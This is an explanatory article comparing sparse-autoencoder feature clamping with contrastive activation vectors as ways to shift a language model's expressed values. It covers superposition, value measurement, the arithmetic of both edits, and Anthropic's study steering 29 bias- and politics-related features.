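# Sparse autoencoder feature clamping versus contrastive vectors for shifting a language model's values

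## What does it mean to shift a model's values by editing its activations?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing the user's prompt or the weights that training fixed. Researchers have used it to reduce social bias, to change when a model refuses a request, and to shift the attitudes and values that its answers express. They mostly shift values in one of two ways. They can compare the model's internal state on two opposed sets of examples and add the average difference to the internal state. Or they can train a second, smaller network to break the internal state into many interpretable parts, and then fix one of those parts at a chosen value.

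### Activations, directions and crowding

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the activation, and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the list as input, computes an adjustment and adds it to the list. The running sum is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token. A researcher who adds something to the stream partway through the stack therefore changes the input to every later layer.

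A list of a few thousand numbers can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and adding a vector to it moves the point. Steering assumes that moving the point in a particular direction has a particular meaning. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. The classic example comes from older word models, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matched the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models represent in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute but also hard to rely on, because finding a direction for one concept in one model is little evidence about other concepts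 or other models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the strong form is almost certainly false, but that directions approximate some human-interpretable concepts well enough to be useful.

Some direct evidence suggests that values can correspond to directions in a model's activations. Lee and colleagues cite a study that found a liberal-to-conservative direction in the middle layers of three models of modest size. They also describe an experiment that shows why definitions matter. Researchers took a small model trained on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the colour of each stone from its activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses one direction. Accuracy was only 62 to 75%, but it rose to 99% when the probe instead classified stones as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent.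 The model had encoded the information using a different concept. Likewise, a language model may or may not encode values using the concepts of "fairness" or "tradition" as a psychologist defines them.

The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than a model has concepts to represent (*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026), so the concepts can't all have mutually perpendicular directions. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network lets directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed this in tiny networks that stored five concepts as the five points of a pentagon. Neighbouring points are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one also picks up about 31% of each neighbour's value. Networks can tolerate this interference if concepts are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

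In a space of thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller than in a pentagon, but they don't vanish. So even if a researcher has found exactly the right direction, steering along it also shifts every other concept whose direction overlaps with it. An unintended change of this kind, whether in another value, fluency or factual accuracy, is called an off-target effect.

### Two ways to find a direction

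The most common way to build a contrastive vector, called difference-in-means, is to collect texts that show a property and texts that show its opposite, run the model on both sets, and subtract the average activation on the second set from the average on the first. The subtraction tends to cancel what the sets share, leaving a direction that reflects their consistent differences. During generation, the researcher scales this vector by a multiplier and adds it to the model's activations. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, built one such vector for each of 19 human values, using pairs of short pieces of advice in which one strongly expressed the value and the other did not. The method needs labelled examples, and any accidental difference between the sets, in length, tone or subject, also ends up in the vector.

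A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, from unlabelled text rather than opposed sets, to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, has an activation value, which is zero on most tokens, and a decoder direction, the vector it adds to the rebuilt activation for each unit of that value. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) mentions features for San Francisco, the chemist Rosalind Franklin, lithium and function calls in computer code. Clamping a feature means fixing its activation value at a chosen number, whatever the input. When Anthropic raised the value of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to talk about the bridge. After the features are learned, a model usually reads the texts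 on which each one is active and writes a short label for it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a feature people can describe well in words may not be one that the network uses.

### Topic, stance and priority

A value target is the attitude, priority or preference that a researcher wants to change, together with the test that measures it. The definition includes the test because changing "the model's values" can mean changing at least three things: how often a topic comes up, which side the model takes on it, or how much weight the model gives it relative to other goods.

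In a hypothetical example, a researcher finds a feature that is active on texts about abortion and turns it up. On 100 open prompts about family life and public policy, the model mentions abortion in 3 answers before the edit and 60 after it. When asked 100 times whether abortion should be legal, it answers yes 70 times both before and after the edit. The edit has changed how often the model brings up abortion but not its stance.

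The feature was active on court rulings, clinic leaflets, sermons and campaign speeches from both sides, which share a subject. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) notes that its automated labels capture the topics of the texts on which a feature is active and do not necessarily indicate the feature's direction. The researchers had picked features by the contexts that activate them, and they saw no inherent reason why those contexts should match the behaviour a feature produces when someone turns it up. Even a label that contains the word "stance" is a guess based on the texts that activate the feature.

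Contrastive vectors can go wrong in the same way. If the positive examples are anti-abortion sermons and the negative ones are recipes, the difference between them mostly reflects the topics of abortion and religion, and only slightly the stance on abortion. If both sets are about abortion but argue opposite sides, the topic largely cancels out and the stance remains.

Suppose the researcher does this properly and the yes answers fall from 70 to 30. She has changed the model's stance on abortion, but she may not have changed how much priority the model gives the issue. Offered a choice between a world with a national abortion ban and a world with cheaper housing, the edited model may still pick cheaper housing every time, as it did before. Two voters who both oppose abortion can also differ in how much priority they give it, and that difference often decides how they vote.

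Psychologists who study values mostly study how people prioritise them. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which recurs in the steering literature, holds that people everywhere recognise much the same values but rank them differently. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) lists the ten values in the original version: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use a later refinement with 19.

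Schwartz arranged the values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence (care for the people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature), share a motivation and support each other. Values on opposite sides, such as universalism and power, conflict. The values form four larger groups, with openness to change opposite conservation (here meaning security, conformity and tradition) and self-transcendence opposite self-enhancement.

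Schwartz's theory also predicts the side effects of an edit. Raising benevolence should raise universalism a little and lower power and achievement, so that pattern is no reason to think the edit was clumsy. A rise in benevolence that also raised power would be more suspicious. The prediction assumes that values in a language model are related as they are in people, which is open to doubt. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the questionnaire answers of two small models to infer a map of which values influence which. The map differed from a reference map based on Schwartz's theory and forecast the side effects of steering better. However, GPT-4o produced the reference map under instructions to follow the theory, so the comparison is with a model's interpretation of Schwartz rather than with human data.

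### How researchers measure a shift

The easiest way to measure a shift in values is to ask the model a multiple-choice attitude question many times, with and without the edit, and count the answers. Anthropic did this with questions on abortion and immigration, drawing ten answers per question. It acknowledged that static multiple-choice questions capture only a narrow part of a model's behaviour in isolated scenarios, and that ten samples leave a good deal of noise. The format can also matter more than the content. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five leading models on 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the option's number instead of its text, doesn't change a question's meaning, but it frequently moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.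 Steering adds another problem, because an edit strong enough to damage the model may simply make it favour option A. This can look like a change in values if the test doesn't vary which answer is listed as option A.

Value questionnaires come from psychology, and the usual one is the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which exists in several lengths. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) describes the 40-item version, in which respondents read short descriptions of fictional people and rate on a six-point scale how much each person resembles them. The scores give a profile over all ten values, so a researcher can see how an edit changes neighbouring and opposing values as well as the target.

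Such a profile may not predict well which replies a model favors. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared the questionnaire profiles of eight open models with profiles drawn from the probability that each model assigned to value-laden replies to real users' queries. Two versions of the questionnaire had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with each other, but the longer version's correlation with the reply probabilities was only 0.31. The researchers argue that this is partly because models can tell what the items measure and give the socially desirable answer. When they reworded the items to hide the value being measured, the models answered less consistently.

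*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between the values models profess and the values they act on. The study turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into choices between actions that express different Schwartz values. Ten models' choices correlated with their questionnaire scores at about 0.3, compared with about 0.4 for 47 human participants. The link is weak in people too, but a steering result on a questionnaire is still limited evidence of what advice the steered model would give.

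Free text is closer to what users see. The model writes a text, and a second model, the judge, rates which values or stance it expresses. Poole and Jahanbakhsh have a judge score each text 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of the 19 values, and they cite earlier work in which such labels agreed with the human consensus more often than individual annotators agreed with each other. Song and colleagues, however, consider the labelling of open-ended answers so error-prone that it can invalidate the resulting profile, and therefore measured the probabilities of fixed replies that human raters had already validated. Much probably depends on the judge's instructions. If the judge scores whether a value is relevant to a text, an edit that only changed the topic will look like a change in values, as in the abortion example.

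Forced choices are the measure best suited to priorities. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, show a model two descriptions of the world, ask which it would prefer and accept only "A" or "B". They repeat the question with the order swapped and do this for many pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. To the resulting choices they fit a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome $x$ a utility drawn from a bell curve with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The chance that the model picks $x$ over $y$ depends on the gap between the two means, measured against their combined spread:

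$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}, \qquad \Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(z)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. If two outcomes have means one unit apart and variances of 0.5 each, the model should pick the better one about 84% of the time. The fit ranks everything on the list on one scale, so an abortion law can be compared with a tax cut. One of their sets contains 150 US policy proposals. By varying quantities, they also derive exchange rates, and they report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

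Khan and colleagues retested that last finding by giving GPT-4o the same countries with a neutral option. It chose "no preference" in every comparison. When they removed the option, a hierarchy of countries reappeared. They conclude that the ranking depends a good deal on how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly, and they consider the forced choices more revealing. Neither experiment can settle which answer is the model's "real" one. If steering shifts a model's fitted utilities, the shift should also hold when a neutral option is added.

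The ranking may or may not affect the model's other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of free-form questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities for seven models and predicted held-out choices with 94% accuracy. Each model was then told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Work done for an outcome the model ranked high beat work done for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, whereas work done after the model was simply urged to do well won 76.8% of its comparisons. An edit that reorders a model's utilities therefore changes its choices between described outcomes, but whether it also changes other behaviour has to be tested separately.

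## How are the two kinds of edit made and applied?

For both edits, the researcher adds a vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer while the model runs. The edits differ in how she finds the vector's direction and in what sets its length on each token.

### Building a contrastive vector

The simplest contrastive vector is the difference between a model's activations on two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on "Love" and "Hate", padding the shorter prompt so that both had the same number of tokens, and subtracted the "Hate" activations at one layer from the "Love" activations. They multiplied the difference by a strength, usually below 15, and added the result to the activations of the user's prompt at a chosen position. This method, which they call activation addition, needs no training, only two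 short runs of the model. With the love vector added, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

A contrastive vector built from a single pair is noisy. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling, frequency and the phrases they usually occur in, and the vector includes all of these differences.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs instead, so that accidents of single pairs tend to average out. Each pair contains the same two-option question twice. One copy ends with the letter of the answer that shows the target behaviour, and the other copy ends with the other letter. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The behaviour here is corrigibility, meaning willingness to let people change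 the model, so the positive copy ends in "(A)" for yes and the negative copy in "(B)" for no. The researchers record the activation at the answer letter and average the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D}\big[a(p,c_+) - a(p,c_-)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $p$ is a question, $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the two answer letters, and $a$ is the activation at the chosen layer.

Both copies contain the same question, so its wording cancels. The answer letter differs within each pair, and Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations always separate by whether the token is "A" or "B". The letter cancels only across pairs, and only if the positive answer is A about as often as B. If a researcher builds a vector for tradition from questions whose traditional answer is always A, part of the vector will push the model toward answering "A". On a multiple-choice test with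 the same layout, that effect will look like a gain in tradition.

The examples don't have to come in pairs. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), who built the steering benchmark *AXBENCH*, had GPT-4o mini write 72 responses that express a concept. The negative set was 72 ordinary responses to other instructions, written by the model they planned to steer. They then computed the difference-in-means over all the tokens in the two sets. With paired examples and one token from each, this gives the same vector as the formula above, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Wu and colleagues trace the difference-in-means technique to 2016 work on image-generating networks, where researchers used it to extract visual attributes.

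### Other directions from labelled examples

Wu and colleagues also compared several other ways to turn labelled examples into a direction.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Wu and colleagues apply it to the positive examples alone, after subtracting their mean, so the result need not reflect the concept. If the positive examples for tradition range from recipes to sermons, the direction may separate recipes from sermons. Linear artificial tomography, a related method, pools the positive and negative examples, pairs them at random, scales each pair's difference to the same length and finds the main direction of the differences. About half of the pairs will mix a positive with a negative example, so the labels have some influence. Neither method determines which way along its direction means "more" of the concept, so the researcher has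 to work that out.

Researchers can also get a direction by training a linear probe to distinguish tokens in positive examples from tokens in negative ones. A direction that separates the examples well may not steer the model well. The probe can give weight to part of the activation only because it helps cancel noise, and adding that part during steering does nothing useful.

A supervised steering vector avoids this problem because the researcher trains it directly for its effect on the model's output. She starts with an arbitrary vector, adds it to the activations, and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model assigns high probability to the positive responses. Wu and colleagues' method, ReFT-r1, trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer toward it. During training, the method adds the direction to every token with a strength set by the direction's highest readings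 on the text, and a penalty keeps the other readings low. The "r1" stands for rank one, because the edit moves activations along a single direction. After training, the researcher steers by adding the vector times a strength, as with difference-in-means.

### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

Researchers mostly choose the layer by trial. Panickssery and colleagues added each vector at every layer in turn, with multipliers of 1 and −1, and measured the change on 50 questions they had not used to build it. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, layer 13 or one close to it worked best. They also found that the examples for refusal abruptly begin to separate by behaviour, rather than by answer letter, between layers 9 and 10. A vector from layer 13 still worked when added at other layers, and worked even better at some earlier ones, but its effect fell steeply around layer 17.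 They suggest that the model has already used the information by then.

Steering methods differ in which tokens they edit. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), a follow-up on the same model family, adds it at every token position, including the prompt. Editing the prompt tokens changes how the model represents the question as well as how it writes the answer.

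The steering strength is meaningful only relative to the length of the vector. The subtraction gives vectors of different lengths for different behaviours, so Panickssery and colleagues rescale them to a common length before applying a multiplier. They rescale only within a layer, because activations usually grow from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues rescale all their vectors, including the difference-in-means vectors, to length 1, except for the supervised steering vector. They then multiply each by the largest reading along its direction in a set of texts and by a factor that they tune for each concept. Steering strengths therefore can't be compared directly between papers.

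Too much strength ruins the text, whatever the units, so Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers. Xie (2025) found in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* that a constant push along a feature's direction often made the model repeat one word, and so let the strength decay instead. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, the strength started at several hundred and fell to about 1 within eight or nine tokens, which was enough to start the model on a step-by-step solution. Decay may suit a task in which the opening determines the rest, but it is less obviously right for a value that should show throughout a long answer.

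### Training a sparse autoencoder

A researcher who wants to clamp a feature needs a trained SAE for the model and layer in question. The SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. For each feature $f$, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation $x$ and adds a constant:

$$\pi_f = w_f\cdot x + b_f$$

This reading becomes the feature's activation value $z_f$ only if it reaches a threshold $\theta_f$, which the SAE learns separately for each feature. Otherwise $z_f$ is zero:

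$$z_f = \pi_f \;\text{ if } \pi_f \ge \theta_f, \qquad z_f = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

This rule is called JumpReLU. If a feature's threshold is 0.3, a reading of 0.2 becomes 0 and a reading of 0.5 stays 0.5. The older ReLU rule sets only negative readings to zero, so it would keep the 0.2, which is probably interference from an overlapping direction. The threshold separates deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how strongly it is active. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) makes this distinction.

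The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the decoder directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its feature's value, together with a constant vector:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small over billions of tokens:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active feature. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features on every token, and none of them would need to have a specific meaning.

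Earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the activation values instead of the number of active features, which makes the SAE underestimate those values. Suppose that one feature alone should contribute 8 units and that $\lambda$ is 2. The SAE then chooses the value $z$ that minimises $(8-z)^2 + 2z$, which is 7. With a fixed penalty of 2 for having the feature active, the best value is 8. But penalising the count makes training harder, because a tiny change to a threshold usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives no signal about which way to move the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced this design, supplies an artificial slope for readings within a narrow window around the threshold. All the other parameters learn only from the reconstruction error.

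In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the older rule and the older penalty to train Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features may miss as much as a third of what the model represents at that layer. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

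Researchers without such a budget mostly use public SAEs. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's two smaller Gemma 2 models and for some layers of the largest.

### Finding and labelling a feature

A trained SAE provides thousands or millions of numbered directions, and the researcher has to find the one she needs. Templeton and colleagues typically wrote one or two short texts about a concept, ran the model on them and looked at the features that were most active on the last token. Sometimes they added a negative text to rule out features that were active for some other reason. They then checked each candidate by looking at the texts in a large corpus that activated it most strongly. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, almost all of these texts mention the bridge, while texts that activate it more weakly also mention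 other bridges and tourist sights.

Public SAEs usually come with labels for their features. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts Gemma Scope's features, publishes labels that were mostly written by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini. Wu and colleagues note that these labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. A researcher who searches the labels for "fairness" may therefore find a feature for the word "fair" and miss one that tracks unequal treatment.

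Some researchers use labelled examples to select the feature. Wu and colleagues tried choosing the feature whose values best separate positive from negative examples. Xie runs the model on the same inputs with and without an instruction, lists the most active features on the last token in each case, and removes those that appear on both lists. For the instruction to write in lower case, this left two features. Their descriptions concern things like audio and punctuation, but both made the model write in lower case more than 90% of the time. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use the tags that people gave to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They run the posts through the model and look for features that are active on most posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and on few others. They also discard features that score low on a measure of how well they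 are likely to steer.

Each feature has an encoder direction, used to detect it, and a decoder direction, used to rebuild it. Steering uses the decoder direction. Jørgensen and Hansen justify this by arguing that a detector's weights, like a probe's, may reflect more than the signal it detects.

### From clamping to addition

Templeton and colleagues established clamping on a large production model. They split the activation at each token into the SAE's reconstruction and the error that the SAE failed to rebuild:

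$$x = \hat{x} + e$$

They then replaced the value of one feature in the reconstruction with a chosen number $c$, left all other features alone and added the error back. In the notation above, the edited activation is

$$x' = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i\neq f} z_i\, d_i + c\,d_f + e$$

The sum over the other features, plus the constant, is just the old reconstruction without feature $f$'s contribution, $\hat{x} - z_f d_f$. Substituting this gives

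$$x' = \hat{x} - z_f d_f + c\,d_f + e = x + (c - z_f)\,d_f$$

Clamping therefore adds a multiple of a fixed direction to the activation, and the size of the addition depends on the input. The other features and the reconstruction error drop out of the calculation, so clamping a feature of a JumpReLU SAE requires only that feature's encoder weights, constant, threshold and decoder direction. For the same reason, a poor reconstruction does no direct damage. If Templeton and colleagues had left out the error, the model would have continued from an activation that lacked up to a third of the original variance, and any change in its answers might have come from that loss instead of from the feature.

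Clamping sets a feature's value to $c$, but the rest of the model receives only the edited activation, and the SAE may not read $c$ if it encodes that activation again. The new reading is $\pi_f + (c - z_f)(w_f\cdot d_f)$. If the feature was already active, $\pi_f$ equals $z_f$, and a clamp that changes the value gives a reading of exactly $c$ only if $w_f\cdot d_f$ is 1. If the feature was inactive, $z_f$ is zero but $\pi_f$ usually isn't, so the reading misses $c$ by $\pi_f$ even if $w_f\cdot d_f$ is 1. The values of other features may also change, because their encoder weights may overlap with $d_f$.

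Many papers on "feature steering" add a constant multiple of the feature's decoder direction to every activation, as one would with a contrastive vector, instead of clamping the feature. Wu and colleagues do this in their main results, and so does Xie. The table shows how far each edit moves the activation along the feature's direction, depending on how active the feature already is.

| Edit | Feature inactive | Active at 0.5 | Active at 10 |
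|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp at 8 | +8 | +7.5 | −2 |
| Clamp at 8, only if the value is lower | +8 | +7.5 | 0 |
| Add 7.5 | +7.5 | +7.5 | +7.5 |
| Set to zero | 0 | −0.5 | −10 |

On a token where the feature is already strong, clamping can weaken it, whereas plain addition makes it stronger still. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises contrastive activation addition for adding the same vector regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present, so that the strength the researcher sets doesn't fully determine the resulting behaviour.

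The difference should matter less than the table suggests, because a feature is inactive on most tokens, and there clamping at 8 and adding 8 are the same edit. Yet on a scale from 0 to 2, Wu and colleagues' steered text scored an average of 0.165 with plain addition and 0.088 with clamping. One possible reason is that a successfully steered model writes about the concept, which makes the feature active on the model's own words. Addition still adds the full amount there, while clamping adds only the difference between the target and the feature's current value. Another possible reason is the implementation. Wu and colleagues' printed formula for clamping omits the encoder's constant and threshold. If their code does the same, the clamp subtracts a non-zero reading even on tokens where the feature is inactive, and the size of the edit varies with parts of the activation that have little to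 do with the concept. Their result is therefore weak evidence against clamping as Templeton and colleagues defined it.

Setting a feature to zero, often called ablation, changes nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive. Researchers can use it to test what the feature contributes to the model's normal behaviour. Subtracting a contrastive vector also changes tokens that never showed the property. So does clamping a feature at a negative value, which no text would produce because a feature's value never falls below zero on its own. The results can still make sense. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for errors in code at a large negative value, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug. The effect is harder to predict for features that represent human values. The negative direction of a contrastive vector points towards examples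 that the researcher chose as the opposite, but a feature for tradition has no such examples, so its negative direction need not mean openness to change.

Templeton and colleagues measure the strength of a clamp in multiples of the feature's maximum value over the SAE's training data, and mostly tried multiples from −10 to 10. They typically had to go outside the feature's natural range. At ten times its maximum, the Golden Gate Bridge feature made the model describe itself as the bridge. Templeton and colleagues guess that related features are normally active together, so one feature has to be very strong to have the same effect alone. At about 100 times the maximum, the model tends to produce nonsense, such as repeating a single token. Jørgensen and Hansen instead clamp at absolute values from 100 to 575 and choose the best value for each feature. In both studies the clamp applies to every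 token, including the user's prompt. Published results for clamping and for contrastive vectors may therefore differ in which tokens were edited as well as in the direction.

### A worked example

An activation with three numbers is enough to show how the edits differ, though real activations have thousands. Let the activation at some token be $x = (3, 1, 0)$, and let a feature for the target value have the decoder direction $d = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. Suppose the encoder also uses $d$ as its weights for this feature and adds a constant of −0.1. It then computes $0.6\times 1 + 0.8\times 0 - 0.1 = 0.5$. This is above the feature's threshold of 0.3, so the feature is active at 0.5.

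Clamping the feature at 8 adds $8 - 0.5 = 7.5$ units of $d$, which is $(0, 4.5, 6)$, and the result is $(3, 5.5, 6)$.

To make the contrastive vector, a researcher runs the model on examples that express the value and examples that do not. Suppose the mean activation is $(5, 4, 4)$ for the first set and $(3, 1, 0)$ for the second, so the difference is $v = (2, 3, 4)$. To apply the edit, she adds $1.5v = (3, 4.5, 6)$ to an activation of $(3, 1, 0)$ and gets $(6, 5.5, 6)$.

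The results agree except in the first coordinate, which the contrastive vector has raised from 3 to 6 and the clamp has left alone. This is because the contrastive vector contains the feature's direction and something more:

$$v = (2,0,0) + 5\,d$$

If the researcher had first scaled $v$ to length 1, the same edit would have needed a multiplier of about 8.1 instead of 1.5. Scaling would not have changed the direction, so the extra part would have stayed the same.

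The extra part $(2, 0, 0)$ may be an accident of the examples. The first coordinate may track the text's length, formality or author, which happened to differ between the positive and negative examples. This is a risk in Wu and colleagues' data, where GPT-4o mini wrote the positive responses and the model being steered wrote the negative ones. Their difference-in-means vectors therefore probably contain some of the difference in style between the two models. The negative examples also mix prose, code and mathematics, whereas each positive example uses only the type that suits its concept. If the extra part is such an accident, the contrastive edit has an off-target effect that the clamp avoids.

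Alternatively, the first coordinate may be part of the value that the feature misses. Features often cover less than their labels imply. Templeton and colleagues found that a single San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE corresponded to two features in the next and eleven narrower ones in the largest. A broad value such as fairness could likewise be spread over features for pay, court procedure and sharing among children, so clamping one would move only that part. Some of the value could also lie in the error $e$, which clamping leaves unchanged. If so, the clamp is incomplete and the contrastive vector correctly moves the first coordinate.

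The arithmetic doesn't support one reading over the other, but experiments can. The researcher could build a second contrastive vector from examples with different authors, lengths and subjects. If the first coordinate of the difference shrinks towards zero, it was probably an accident of the original examples. She could also add only the extra part, here $(3, 0, 0)$, and run the test that defines her value target. If the model's answers shift towards the value, the feature was missing part of it. If only the style changes, the contrastive vector had picked up style as well as the value.

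Xie describes a common adjustment that makes the comparison less clear. It scales the edited activation back to its original length so that later layers don't receive unusually large numbers. In the example, $x$ has a length of about 3.2 and the clamped activation a length of about 8.7. Scaling it back gives roughly $(1.1, 2.0, 2.2)$. The first coordinate, which the clamp was not supposed to change, has fallen from 3 to 1.1. After this step, an edit along one feature's direction weakens everything else in the activation, and stronger edits weaken it more.

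### What each method costs and needs

Both methods require access to a model's activations while it runs, so outside researchers can use them on open-weight models but not on models they can reach only through a chat window.

With that access, making a contrastive vector takes little time or money. Panickssery and colleagues produced one in under five minutes on a single graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Wu and colleagues put the cost of generating 144 examples for a concept at about $0.008. At that rate, examples for 16,000 concepts, roughly the number of features in the smaller Gemma Scope SAEs, would cost about $130. It is harder to write examples that hold the topic fixed and vary only the stance or the priority.

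Training an SAE takes far more computation than making a contrastive vector. Lieberum and colleagues say the high cost of training a full set has limited research outside industry. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists the training data for Gemma Scope's SAEs for a middle layer of the smallest Gemma 2 model as 4 billion tokens for the version with about 16,000 features and 16 billion for the one with about a million. Each token gives an activation of 2,304 numbers, so training even the smaller version meant processing some nine trillion numbers. Once an SAE is published, other researchers can use all its features with almost no further computation, but they are limited to the SAEs that exist. Wu and colleagues had to steer the instruction-tuned version of that model with SAEs trained on the version without instruction tuning, because no others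 were available.

A large dictionary may still lack a feature for a particular value. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. They estimate that if a concept appears once in a billion tokens, an SAE needs on the order of a billion live features before one is likely to represent it specifically. Tradition and fairness are common subjects, but a particular stance on a particular law may be too rare to have its own feature. A contrastive vector can be computed for any value by subtracting two means, but this is also a weakness, because the subtraction gives a direction even if the model has no single direction for the value.

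Editing with SAE features can require labelled examples as well as a trained SAE. Xie, Jørgensen and Hansen, and Wu and colleagues, need both when they select features by comparing examples. Templeton and colleagues expect features to be useful mainly because an SAE can find abstractions that nobody thought to specify in advance. That is less useful to a researcher who already knows which value she wants to shift and can write good examples of it and its opposite.

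## What happens to a model's attitudes when single features are turned up or down?

Three studies have turned single SAE features up or down and then measured a model's attitudes or values, though none clamped a feature in the strict sense. Anthropic, and later the political scientist Wendy Tam, added a fixed multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the activation, while Kang and colleagues multiplied the feature's existing value.

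### Anthropic's 29 features

Until autumn 2024, the evidence that features could steer a large model consisted mostly of striking examples, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Anthropic's study that October was an important early one because it measured the effects of steering with standard tests.

Durmus and colleagues (2024) chose 29 features related to social bias and politics from those that Templeton and colleagues had extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet. They describe the source as a "34M parameter SAE", but the features' ID numbers run past 33 million, so it must be the SAE with 34 million features. The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* lists all 29. Some are openly political, such as those for left-wing ideology, opposition to abortion and the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers. Others concern age, gender, race or disability, or neutrality and balance. A few,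 such as one for Asian food, have little to do with these topics.

Anthropic steered at every token, including those in the question. To see how strongly they could steer the model without harming its accuracy, the researchers tested each feature at nine strengths from −20 to 20 on MMLU, which covers general knowledge in many subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. Accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Anthropic was surprised that the usable range was the same for all 29 features. One possible reason is that the damage depends more on the size of an edit to the activation than on its direction. Anthropic itself suspects that adding a constant can produce internal states unlike any the model normally has.

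Turning up the feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" changed how the model completed a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered six endings, one of which made the nurse a man. At strength 5, it gave a single ending with "she" and explained that women have historically dominated nursing. At strength 12, well outside the usable range, it abandoned the sentence and discussed the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

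To measure political attitudes, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration and counted how often it chose the anti-abortion or anti-immigration answer. Within the range from −5 to 5, turning up the pro-life feature raised anti-abortion choices by 50%, and turning up the left-wing feature lowered them by 47%. These are apparently percentage points, since Anthropic also writes "by 25%" for a fall from 25% to nearly zero. They also seem to compare the two ends of the range, so part of the 50-point rise may come from turning the feature down.

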